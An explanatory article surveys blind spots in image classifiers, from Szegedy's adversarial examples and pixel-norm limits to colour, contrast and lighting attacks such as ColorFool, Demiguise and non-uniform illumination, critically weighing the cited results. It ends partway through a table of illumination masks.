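# Blind spots of deep neural networks revealed by semantically plausible image changes

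## What is a blind spot in a vision model?

A blind spot in a vision model is a region of possible images in which the model's answers differ systematically from what people see. A vision model is a program that takes in a picture and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of the main object, an answer to a question about the scene, or the next movement of a robot arm. Nearly all vision models today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, set by training on example pictures. Developers usually grade a model by its share of correct answers on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs kept out of training. A high share is good evidence that the model will do well on similar photographs, but much weaker evidence that it will recognise a mug from one of those photographs under a yellow lamp or from below.

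Researchers have searched for such failures since 2013. At first they altered pixels in ways that nobody could see. Later, many turned to changes in colour, light, viewpoint or material, which anyone could describe. Over that time, "blind spot" has taken on several meanings, which are easy to confuse because each describes some mismatch between a model and a person.

### From pixels to class scores

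To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the list $x$ holds 150,528 numbers. Researchers commonly scale them to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). An image classifier is a function $f$ that turns this list of $d$ numbers into one score for each of $C$ classes, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

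$$f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c f(x)_c$$

The function is defined without reference to objects, surfaces or lamps. Training adjusts it until the right class gets the highest score for most of the labelled photographs. Its output for other images depends on the design of the network, the choice of training data and a good deal of chance.

The two dominant designs for vision models are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and combines their responses over many layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should contribute to the description of the others. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text, either by scoring how well a caption fits an image or by answering questions about the image in words.

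### How adversarial examples came to light

An assumption so natural that few people had checked it says that a tiny change to a picture should leave the classifier's answer alone. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking for exceptions. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

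$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

The second condition keeps every value within the range of a valid image. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with an optimisation routine. It lowered a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss, which is small when the scores favour the label $l$. They then tuned the weight to get a change just large enough for the network to assign that label.

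The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, they showed altered pictures that look the same as the originals but that the network always labelled "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per value) was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They named such inputs adversarial examples, a term now used for any input that someone alters on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer.

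Szegedy and colleagues compared optimised distortions with random noise to test whether any disturbance would cause the errors. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, an average optimised distortion of 0.058 was enough to make one small network wrong on every training image. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors in the same network, and even noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits left about half of the answers correct. The paper describes the errors as lying in low-probability "pockets" of image space, which random sampling around a picture almost never hits but an optimiser finds easily.

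The other surprise was that altered images made to fool one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks of identical design on each. Of the altered test images made for the first network, 5.9% also fooled the second, not much above its ordinary error rate of 2.1%. When the same changes were enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, 43% of the images fooled the second network, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The direction of the change therefore carried over between networks with no training images in common, but the change had to be larger to fool the second network often. The team concluded that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots" whose structure depends on the data in a way that is not obvious. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely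 rare yet lie close to nearly every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

Progress since then has been slow even on this narrow problem, according to *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial machine learning research. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending VLMs, still describes them as highly vulnerable to small optimised changes.

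### The pixel-norm limit

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that works. Most later studies fix a size in advance and ask whether any change within it works. They measure size with a norm, a formula that boils a list of differences down to one number, and the resulting pixel-norm limit on an altered image $x'$ is

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

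With $p=2$, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers. As $p$ grows towards infinity, it approaches the largest change to any single value, which is the version researchers use most.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models, is the usual benchmark. For the 32-by-32-pixel images in the CIFAR datasets, it allows a maximum change of 8/255 or a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For ImageNet, the maximum change is 4/255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the ranking reports accuracy under a set of strong attacks, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

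The limit stands in for a judgement about how people would label the changed image. Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier work, which chose them so that any change within the limit should leave the true label the same. They also call robustness to these changes necessary but not sufficient.

### One term, several meanings

Szegedy and colleagues found over-sensitivity, in which the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. The opposite failure is under-sensitivity, in which the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not. Researchers also call this a blind spot. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a goose and moved its pixel values step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, choosing each step so that the network's confidence in "goose"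 stayed high. People plainly see the final picture as a dog, but a standard convolutional network still labelled it a goose with very high confidence. They found the same behaviour in vision transformers, and along whole paths between images.

Other researchers use the term for failures on unaltered images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of images $\Psi$ in a dataset $D$ that share a human-understandable concept and on which the model $f$ performs much worse than on the rest. This is written $p(f,\Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$, where $p$ is a measure of performance such as the share of a class that the model recognises. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of a model that is less accurate on "tennis rackets without people" than on other pictures.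 Newer work, such as *CB-SLICE* (2026), often uses the term "error slice" instead. *GH-ESD* (2025) states the usual criterion as a threshold, requiring the average loss inside the group to exceed the overall average by more than a chosen amount $\tau$.

The definition requires a shared concept because a group of errors can be misleading on its own. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. Someone who collected the other 10% would have a group of zebra-with-people pictures with zero accuracy, and could easily conclude that the model fails on such pictures in general. A group of mistakes is a blind spot only if the model also tends to get new images of the same description wrong.

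These meanings describe different evidence, but more than one can apply to the same model. Suppose a model's errors cluster on ordinary photographs taken at dusk. Dimming the light in a daytime photograph then moves it into the group where errors are common, so the model also appears over-sensitive to a change of light.

### Changes that a person can describe

Dimming the light is a semantic change, meaning one described by a property of the scene, such as colour, light, pose or material, rather than by separate pixel values. It can be written as $T(x; s)$, where $T$ is the kind of change and $s$ is a short list of settings. For a colour shift, $s$ might be an angle on the colour wheel (the hue), and for a lamp it might be two coordinates and a brightness. $T$ can be a formula that acts on the pixels, or a graphics program that redraws the scene with the lamp moved. An attacker working pixel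 by pixel on a 224 by 224 image can adjust 150,528 numbers, whereas a semantic change may have two or three settings.

Perhaps the simplest case is $T(x; s) = \alpha x + \beta$, with $s = (\alpha, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ scales the contrast, $\beta$ shifts the brightness, and $(1, 0)$ leaves the image unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, applied it to MNIST digits and tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on freshly made adversarial examples. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0$, the digits remained easy to read and the network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.2% to 98.4%. But small pixel attacks succeeded on 94.85% of the altered digits, against 9.7% of the originals. Part of this increase arises because the same budget of pixel change has more effect on a fainter digit.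 When the budget was reduced in proportion to the contrast, the attacks still succeeded on 52.3%. Zhang and colleagues use "blind spot" in another sense, to mean regions of natural images with few training examples nearby, where the network can still classify correctly but has lost its protection against attack.

For a wrong answer on $T(x; s)$ to count as over-sensitivity, the change must preserve the correct answer. Write $h(x)$ for the answer that people give to the task. The model fails at settings $s$ if it was right on the original and

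$$h(T(x;s)) = h(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \hat{y}(T(x;s)) \neq h(x)$$

Under-sensitivity is the reverse case, in which $h$ changes but $\hat{y}$ does not. Whether the condition holds depends on the task as much as on the image. For example, changing a traffic light from red to green doesn't affect the answer to "what object is this?" but reverses the answer to "may the car go?"

A plausible change must also be one that could occur in a real photograph, and it must leave the correct answer clear to a person. Many semantic changes fail this test. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) criticises two well-known colour methods, one of which shifts the hue and saturation of a whole image, for producing unrealistic pictures that people notice at once. The notation does not rule out such changes, so someone has to restrict $s$ to sensible values and then check the resulting images by eye.

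### Random settings and optimised search

For a given kind of change and a range of sensible settings, a tester can draw settings at random and count the errors, or use optimised search to find settings that make the model fail. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the model gets each test image wrong at 1% of the settings, with a different 1% for each image. Random draws then give an accuracy of 99%, while a thorough search finds a failure for every image and gives an accuracy of zero.

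Both figures are valid. The random figure estimates how often errors would occur in use, but only if the tester samples settings about as often as they occur in practice, which is a big assumption. The searched figure shows whether errors exist within the range, which matters most where someone might look for them or where a single error could do serious harm. RobustBench includes both kinds of test. It averages accuracy over common image corruptions at several levels of severity, and it uses worst-case attacks within pixel-norm limits.

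If a tester searches for a failure by changing individual pixels and finds none, that is weak evidence that none exists, because a better optimiser might have found one. If a semantic change has only two or three settings, the tester can try a fine grid of combinations and come close to certainty. This practical advantage of semantic changes doesn't depend on their realism.

### A slightly brighter picture

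Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in which no value exceeds 0.9, and add 0.1 to every value. A person sees the same picture, slightly brighter. The largest change to any value is 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than three times the customary limit of 8/255 and more than six times the stricter one that RobustBench applies to ImageNet. The Euclidean distance is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528 \times 0.1^2} \approx 38.8$$

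That distance grows with the number of pixels, so it should be compared with a limit for pictures of the same size. The same brightening of a 32 by 32 CIFAR picture gives a distance of about 5.5, eleven times the limit of 0.5. The 8/255 limit allows a uniform brightening of at most 0.031.

Whether the limit is on maximum change or Euclidean distance, raising it enough to include the brightened picture would not help, because it would also admit changes of about the same size that ruin the picture for many viewers. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed CIFAR-10 pictures to online participants, who chose one of ten labels for each. Participants were right 91% of the time on unaltered pictures, but only 36% of the time on pictures that the researchers had deliberately made to look unlike the originals, with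 a maximum change of exactly 0.1. In a second experiment, the Euclidean distance was fixed at 6, close to the brightened picture's 5.5, and accuracy fell from 93% to 57%.

These were thumbnails, which are hard to recognise even when unaltered, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might not have impaired people's recognition. But smaller limits would exclude even more of the harmless changes. Slight shifts and rotations already fall far outside the limits. In two examples that Sharif and colleagues measured, a dog and a horse that people recognise easily, at least one pixel value had changed by 0.87 or more on the scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore withstand every change that a pixel-norm limit permits without having been tested on images taken under a brighter lamp or with the camera turned slightly.

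## How do plausible colour and contrast changes mislead a classifier?

An attacker who gives up the pixel-norm limit needs another way to keep the picture recognisable. The earliest colour method preserved shapes but allowed any colour change. A later one restricted the colours in each region according to what the region showed, and a third replaced the pixel norm with a computed estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. All three caused many classifier errors, but it is less clear how many came from plausible changes.

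### Turning the colour wheel

Psychologists have found that people name new objects by shape more than by size or texture. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a picture with intact shapes and wrong colours should therefore keep its label. They described each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). Their method adds one number to every hue and another to every saturation, and leaves the value alone:

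$$x'_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x'_V = x_V$$

Hue wraps around because the wheel is a circle, while clipping keeps saturation within its limits. Value is only a rough measure of perceived brightness. Pure yellow looks far brighter than pure blue, but both have a value of 1, and half a turn of the wheel swaps them.

The search needs only the model's predictions. On trial $i$, counting from 0, it draws $\delta_H$ from the whole colour wheel and $\delta_S$ from the range $-i/1000$ to $i/1000$. It stops when the prediction changes or after 1,000 trials. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and by trial 100 the saturation can change by at most 0.1.

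Hosseini and Poovendran attacked VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, by shifting the colours of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs showing ten classes of animal and vehicle. The network's accuracy fell from 93.6% on the original test images to 5.7% on the shifted ones. More than 14% of the images fooled it on the first trial, after a single random change of hue.

A thousand trials will usually find even a rare failure, so the 5.7% shows that nearly every picture has some colour shift that changes the classifier's answer. The 14% is closer to the effect of an arbitrary hue shift. Both figures include implausible changes, since a hue drawn from the whole wheel can turn a green frog purple. Hosseini and Poovendran support their claim that the results look natural with sample pictures only.

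A classifier that mislabels a recognisable purple frog is still over-sensitive. By adjusting only two settings, the search produced a chosen wrong label in 35.4% of attempts, or about three of the nine wrong labels for an average picture. A network adversarially trained against small pixel changes did only slightly better than the ordinary one, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on colour-shifted copies helped much more, leaving it with 69.1% accuracy under attack.

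### Limiting colour by region

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2020), in *ColorFool*, objected that these shifts ignore the content of the picture and often look unnatural. Viewers accept a wall in almost any colour but notice a green face at once. Their method uses a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 150 kinds of region, then singles out four categories whose colours people judge strictly: people, vegetation, water and sky.

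ColorFool works in the Lab colour space, where $L$ is lightness, $a$ runs from green (negative) to red (positive) and $b$ from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). It never changes $L$ or the colours of people. Vegetation must stay on the green side of $a$ and the yellow side of $b$, while water and sky must stay on the green and blue sides. The method enforces these limits by restricting the range from which it draws each shift. If the $a$ values of a lawn run from −40 to −10, for example, the permitted shifts run from −88 to +10, so that no pixel crosses zero or falls below −128, the end of the scale. Other regions can take any shift. On trial $n$ of $N$, the method multiplies each draw by $n/N$, so it tries small changes first. It stops when the classifier's answer changes.

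The team tested ColorFool on scene photographs, CIFAR-10 and 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each of 1,000 classes. The table below shows how often images made to fool ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, changed the predictions of that network and two others. BIM, a standard attack, makes small pixel changes within a limit. The last column shows NIMA, an automatic estimate of image quality, on which the unaltered photographs scored 5.23.

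| Method | ResNet-50 (attacked) | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 4.88 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without regional limits | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% | 5.24 |

The regional limits weaken the attack by only about three points on ResNet-50. This small loss is less striking because the limits don't keep the whole picture natural, since the four protected categories leave out most of what ImageNet depicts. ColorFool can give a dog, a lemon or a fire engine any colour. It therefore often restricts the colours of the background more than those of the object that the classifier has to name.

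The NIMA quality scores don't settle the matter either. The version without limits scores the same as the full method, even though Shamsabadi and colleagues describe its colours as unrealistic, so the scores don't reflect the difference the limits were meant to make. Human judgements are less favourable. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that people readily spot both hue-shifted pictures and those from a later method that recolours each region from a realistic range.

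Colour changes transferred far better than small pixel changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that this is because BIM fits its changes closely to the details of one network, whereas randomly drawn colours are not fitted in this way. But some of the apparent transfer may reflect a general fragility to colour changes. If a single random hue shift changes one answer in seven on CIFAR-10, a strongly recoloured picture may mislead a second network even if its colours were not chosen by attacking the first. Szegedy and colleagues checked for general fragility in their early work by testing random noise of the same size. The ColorFool comparison lacks a similar check, such as random recolouring of matching strength. It also counts any change of answer as a success, even where the original answer was wrong, and AlexNet was right on only 51.7% of the unaltered ImageNet photographs.

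Repeated runs of ColorFool give better evidence that the errors have some structure. The team ran it 500 times on each of 13 photographs, with fresh random draws each time, and most runs on a given photograph ended at the same wrong label. The failures also persist after JPEG compression and median filtering, which remove fine pixel patterns but leave a colour shift across a whole region largely intact. On CIFAR-10, combining two defences in a network cut BIM's success rate from 96.9% to 50.0% but left ColorFool's above 99%.

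The results vary widely with the network and the images. When Fazlija and colleagues applied the hue and saturation shift to 2,966 ImageNet photographs that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly, it fooled the network on only 14.2% of them. The adversarially trained network in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment had failed on nearly all the shifted images. The two experiments differ in image size, number of classes and choice of photographs, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap. But they rule out the general claim that pixel-based training is useless against colour changes.

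### Measuring change with a network's own features

The third method lets every pixel change, without any rules about colour, and penalises the result according to a perceptual distance. This distance uses a neural network's internal features to measure how much images differ, and is meant to follow human judgement.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced the version that the attack uses, known as LPIPS. To compare two pictures, it passes both through a trained classifier, here a VGG network, and reads off the filter responses at five layers. At each position $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, the responses form a list of numbers $\phi^l_{ij}$, one for each filter. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, written $\hat\phi^l_{ij}$, and compares the scaled lists:

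$$\mathcal{D}(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}(x) - \hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}(x')\right) \right\|_2^2$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, so the inner sum becomes an average over positions. The weights $w_l$ make some filters count more than others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur and shifts of lightness, colour, contrast and saturation. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Distances computed from the features of three ordinary classification networks agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Euclidean pixel distance. The network features did modestly better than pixel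 distance, but the test used small patches and distortions that were not designed to exploit the measure.

The formula helps to explain why a large, smooth change can have so little effect on a classifier. Many filters in the early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. One such filter might subtract the first of three pixels from the third. On the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, its response is 0.2. Adding 0.1 to all three leaves the response at 0.2, although the Euclidean change is 0.17. Lowering the first by 0.05 and raising the third by 0.05 increases the response to 0.3, although the Euclidean change is only 0.07. The uniform brightening is therefore the larger change when measured by a pixel norm, even though it has no effect on the filter's response.

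The scaling step largely cancels changes in contrast. Suppose that two filters respond with 0.3 and 0.4, which scale to 0.6 and 0.8. Halving the contrast halves the responses to 0.15 and 0.2, which also scale to 0.6 and 0.8. In a real VGG network, the cancellation is only approximate, because each layer also adds fixed constants and some filters respond to average colour. Still, an optimiser penalised by this distance should tend to favour broad shifts over speckle.

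### The Demiguise attack

*Demiguise Attack* combines this distance with a term that rewards a wrong answer. If $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $f(x')_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \;\; \lambda\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') + \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; 0 \Big)$$

The second term falls to zero once $t$ has the highest score, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. The optimiser starts from the original picture and adjusts the pixels to lower the total, for up to 1,000 rounds. A standard substitution, $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh u + 1)$, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. This is the Carlini–Wagner attack with a different distance in place of the usual Euclidean pixel distance.

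The Demiguise team tested its attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly. With full access to a model, both Demiguise and the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it every time, so the perceptual distance made no difference to the success rate. Its advantage had to be in how the altered pictures looked, which the team judged from examples, or in how well they fooled other models.

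For the transfer tests, the team added the perceptual penalty to MI-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated steps with momentum. Success against other networks rose by 10% to 30% overall, both within the ResNet family and between different designs. Randomly varying the input during the search raised it further, to as much as 92%. However, the team allowed large changes, letting each value move by up to 0.4. Even if that figure refers to pixel values after the usual rescaling for ImageNet networks, it is about 23/255, nearly six times RobustBench's limit. Ordinary MI-FGSM had the same limit, so the comparison is fair, but the high success rates do not apply to subtle alterations.

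The team also tried HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's final label. It fooled ResNet-50 on 94.9% of the photographs with either distance. The perceptual distance gave a much higher success rate on only one of the four networks, Inception-v3, where it reached 99.1%, compared with 69.1% for the other distance.

In the same experiment, ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 on 48.1% of the photographs, compared with 91.7% in its own paper. Leaving out photographs that the model had already got wrong can't explain the gap. ResNet-50 was right on 72.6% of the original ColorFool set, so even if every other photograph had counted as a success, the attack must have worked on about 89% of those it had got right. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of photographs, the length of the search and the software. Because results can differ this much between experiments, a single success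 rate for a colour attack can mislead.

Demiguise images made to fool classifiers also mislead object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture. In the attack's best case, 89.8% of the 1,000 images got a wrong label or no label. The paper gives no matching figure for the unaltered photographs, and the detectors had learned a different set of categories from the classifiers, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

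### What the perturbation alone contains

In one experiment, *Demiguise Attack* subtracted each original picture from its altered version and gave the classifier only the difference. ResNet-50 assigned these differences either the original label or the adversarial one in 81.11% of cases, compared with 39.86% for perturbations from the pixel-norm attack. The other three networks showed similar gaps, with Demiguise rates between 72.51% and 86.51%.

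The team takes this as evidence that the perturbations carry semantic information. They do carry some information, since two labels picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 would match only 0.2% of the time, but by that standard the pixel-norm perturbations also carry a great deal. Demiguise perturbations are also much larger, and a classifier may find a faint pattern harder to recognise. Enlarging the pixel-norm perturbations to the same size before the test would have separated the effect of size from the effect of content.

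Combining the two labels in one figure hides the more interesting result. Recall the contrast change from the previous section, $x' = \alpha x + \beta$. Its perturbation is

$$x' - x = (\alpha - 1)\,x + \beta$$

which is a faint copy of the photograph itself, or a faint negative if the contrast has gone down. A classifier might well give such a copy the original label. If most of the 81.11% were original labels, the result would fit a change of contrast. But if most were adversarial labels, the attack would have been painting traces of another object into the scene, and no lamp does that. The paper does not report the two separately.

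### Do the perturbations simulate a change of light?

*Demiguise Attack* claims that its perturbations can "somewhat" simulate real-world changes in illumination and contrast, and so help to expose blind spots. If that were true, the attack would also test how a classifier handles ordinary changes in lighting and contrast. The argument assumes that VGG features follow human perception. Objects look different under different light, and the team writes that "we happen to find our perturbations very similar to these" changes.

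This argument rests on visual resemblance. Unlike a physical model of light, the objective has no terms for lamps, surfaces or shadows. The optimiser can change each of a picture's 150,528 values separately, provided that VGG's features stay about the same. Smooth shading meets this condition, for the reasons given above, but so does any other change that barely affects those features.

One of the paper's demonstrations suggests that the attack can change an image in ways that lighting could not. It made ResNet-50 give a photograph of a school bus seven different wrong labels, each chosen in advance. By comparison, Hosseini and Poovendran's two colour settings could produce only about a third of the wrong labels in a ten-class problem. It would be surprising if a change of lighting alone could produce all seven. The demonstration uses a single photograph, so it is only a reason for doubt.

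A further difficulty is that the attack uses one neural network, VGG, to check that a picture has hardly changed while it looks for errors in another. One of its targets, VGG-19, belongs to the same family. Balasubramanian and colleagues have shown that ordinary networks can be under-sensitive to changes that people see plainly. A perceptual distance based on VGG could have the same weakness and be small even when the change is conspicuous.

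Some evidence supports LPIPS. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) examined pairs of pictures that a network represents almost identically, and measured how similar they looked using both human judgements and LPIPS. The two methods ranked the networks in much the same order, and the paper calls LPIPS a reliable proxy for human judgement. But the scores themselves could differ widely. For one adversarially trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the score was 38.83% from people and 4.00% from LPIPS, so LPIPS was stricter in this case. Unlike Demiguise, the experiment did not run an optimiser against LPIPS, and a measure that is adequate for ordinary comparisons may be unreliable when images are optimised against it.

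Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) tested changes in the colour of light more directly in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*. They measured how far the colour of the light on a natural image can shift before people notice, and compared this boundary with the one implied by each of six image quality measures, including a VGG version of LPIPS. On ImageNet pictures, the LPIPS boundary differed from the human one by 0.02 in colour coordinates, and the boundary for plain pixel difference differed by 0.008. The uncertainties overlap, so this doesn't prove that pixel difference is better, but it doesn't support the idea that a small VGG distance is a sign of natural light. None of the six measures matched people on all the changes tested, which also included rotation, shifting and scaling.

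A fairly simple analysis would test the claim much better. A uniform change in the colour of the light multiplies each colour channel of a picture by a roughly constant factor, at least before the camera's own processing. Moving a lamp to one side makes that factor vary across the scene, depending on the surfaces. One could find the lighting change of this kind that best fits each Demiguise image, remove whatever it doesn't explain, and run the classifier on the result. If the classifier were still wrong, a change of light would be enough to cause the error. If it now classified the image correctly, the error would depend on the pattern that was removed, even if the whole perturbation looked like shading.

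Photographs of the same object under real lamps would be even stronger evidence, especially if the model failed under the lighting that the fit had predicted. Recomputing the distances without a classifier's features would also help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) offers a measure that doesn't depend on a pre-trained deep network, so it is less likely to share VGG's weaknesses. A large disagreement between the two measures would identify the pictures that people should look at first, though agreement would not show that a change is natural.

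## How can a change of light alone cause an error?

The brightness that a camera records depends on both the surface and the lamp. For a matt surface, the brightness $I$ of a pixel is roughly

$$I = R \times S$$

where $R$ is the reflectance, the share of incoming light that the surface sends back, and $S$ is the amount of light arriving there. A pale surface ($R = 0.8$) in weak light ($S = 0.2$) gives 0.16, and so does a dark surface ($R = 0.2$) in strong light ($S = 0.8$). From that pixel alone nobody could tell pale from dark, and no amount of training would help a network to do so.

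Comparing neighbouring pixels can help a model separate surface from lighting. When the two surfaces are side by side, their pixel values are 0.16 and 0.04 in the weak light, and 0.64 and 0.16 in the strong light. The pale surface is four times as bright in both cases, so a model that relies on ratios between neighbouring pixels can be unaffected by the strength of the light, provided both surfaces receive the same amount. The two sides of a shadow's edge receive different amounts. If a shadow crosses the pale surface, the sunny part might have a value of 0.64 and the shaded part 0.16, the same values as pale and dark paint side by side in the strong light. To tell a shadow from paint, the model needs wider context, such as the shape of the edge or whether it continues past the object.

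The equation also provides a test for any altered image that is meant to show new lighting. If only the light changes, from $S$ to $S'$, then

$$\frac{I'}{I} = \frac{R \times S'}{R \times S} = \frac{S'}{S}$$

The reflectance cancels, so when the light changes, two surfaces that share it must change by the same factor. Adding 0.1 to the pair in strong light gives 0.74 and 0.26, increases by factors of 1.16 and 1.63. No change of lamp can do that, though haze or glare might, because both add stray light across the scene. The values a camera stores aren't proportional to the light, but they often come close to following a power law, so the values for both surfaces would still change by the same factor.

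### One factor for the whole picture

The simplest lighting change multiplies every pixel value by the same number, as a longer exposure would. *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests this change on 50,000 ImageNet photographs at 24 brightness levels, from 0.5 to 2.9 times the original values. Despite the title, the test contains no cast shadows. The table shows the accuracy of six convolutional networks at five of the levels.

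| Brightness factor | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | VGG19 | GoogleNet | MobileNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| 1 (unaltered) | 85.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 75.9 | 80.7 | 71.6 |
| 1.5 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 |
| 2.9 | 53.9 | 53.2 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 46.3 | 28.5 |

Darkening is the cleaner of the experiment's two tests because halving the pixel values loses only some fine gradation. The picture still fits the equation, and a person sees the same scene, but dimmer. Darkening lowered DenseNet's accuracy by about 3 points and AlexNet's by about 13. These are average drops at a fixed setting, with no search for the worst one.

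Brightening is harder to interpret because any value that passes the top of the scale becomes plain white. At a factor of 2, everything above half of full brightness turns white, and at 2.9, everything above about a third does. Overexposed photographs do exist, but people can't see the lost detail either. Hu and colleagues describe the visual information as barely changed, which is hard to accept at the highest factors without a test on people.

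Strong light also changes the ranking of the networks. GoogleNet starts nearly 7 points behind VGG19 and ends almost 8 ahead, so accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to tolerance of strong light. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both score much higher on unaltered pictures here than in the ColorFool experiment, with AlexNet right on 71.6% compared with 51.7%. This is probably because many of the pictures came from the networks' training data, in which case the losses on new photographs could be different.

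### Brightness that varies across the picture

A window on one side of a room brightens one side of a photograph. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, imitated this with twelve fixed patterns, or masks. Each mask gives a number $a(x,y)$ for every position in a 32-by-32-pixel image, and the attack adds it to the pixel after scaling it by a weight $k$:

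$$I'(x,y) = I(x,y) + k\,a(x,y)$$

The team tried 23 weights from −2.2 to 2.2. Every picture gets the same mask, so the attack requires no search and no knowledge of the network.

Accuracy fell as the weight moved towards either extreme. The table shows results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, at $k = -1.4$, where positive mask values darken the picture. Each loss is a share of the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The mask values are calculated from the formulas and given in units of the usual 0 to 255 scale. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, TinyImageNet has 200 and Caltech-256 has 257.

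| Mask | Pattern | Values of $a$ | CIFAR-10 loss | TinyImageNet loss | Caltech-256 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slope | 0 to 97 | 8.6% | 32.5% | 28.5% |
| 2 | Nearly flat | 40 to 60 | 7.2% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| 3 | Slope | 21 to 79 | 7.4% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | Slope | 3 to 100 | 7.2% | 30.7% | 25.8% |
| 5 | Strongest in the corners | 0 to 256 | 13.2% | 53.7% | 47.2% |
| 6 | Strong central patch | −112 to 144 | 66.7% | 89.9% | 86.7% |
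| 7 | Weaker central patch | −156 to 100 | 32.1% | 73.9% | 67.3% |
| 8 | Weakest central patch | −206 to 50 | 9.8% | 53.3% | 43.8% |
| 9 | Stripes | −58 to 97 | 54.7% | 85.4% | 87.6% |
| 10 | Stripes, other direction | −59 to 97 | 50.9% | 72.6% | 81.8% |
| 11 | Different slope in each quarter | 21 to 100 | 11.0% | 39.1% | 36.2% |
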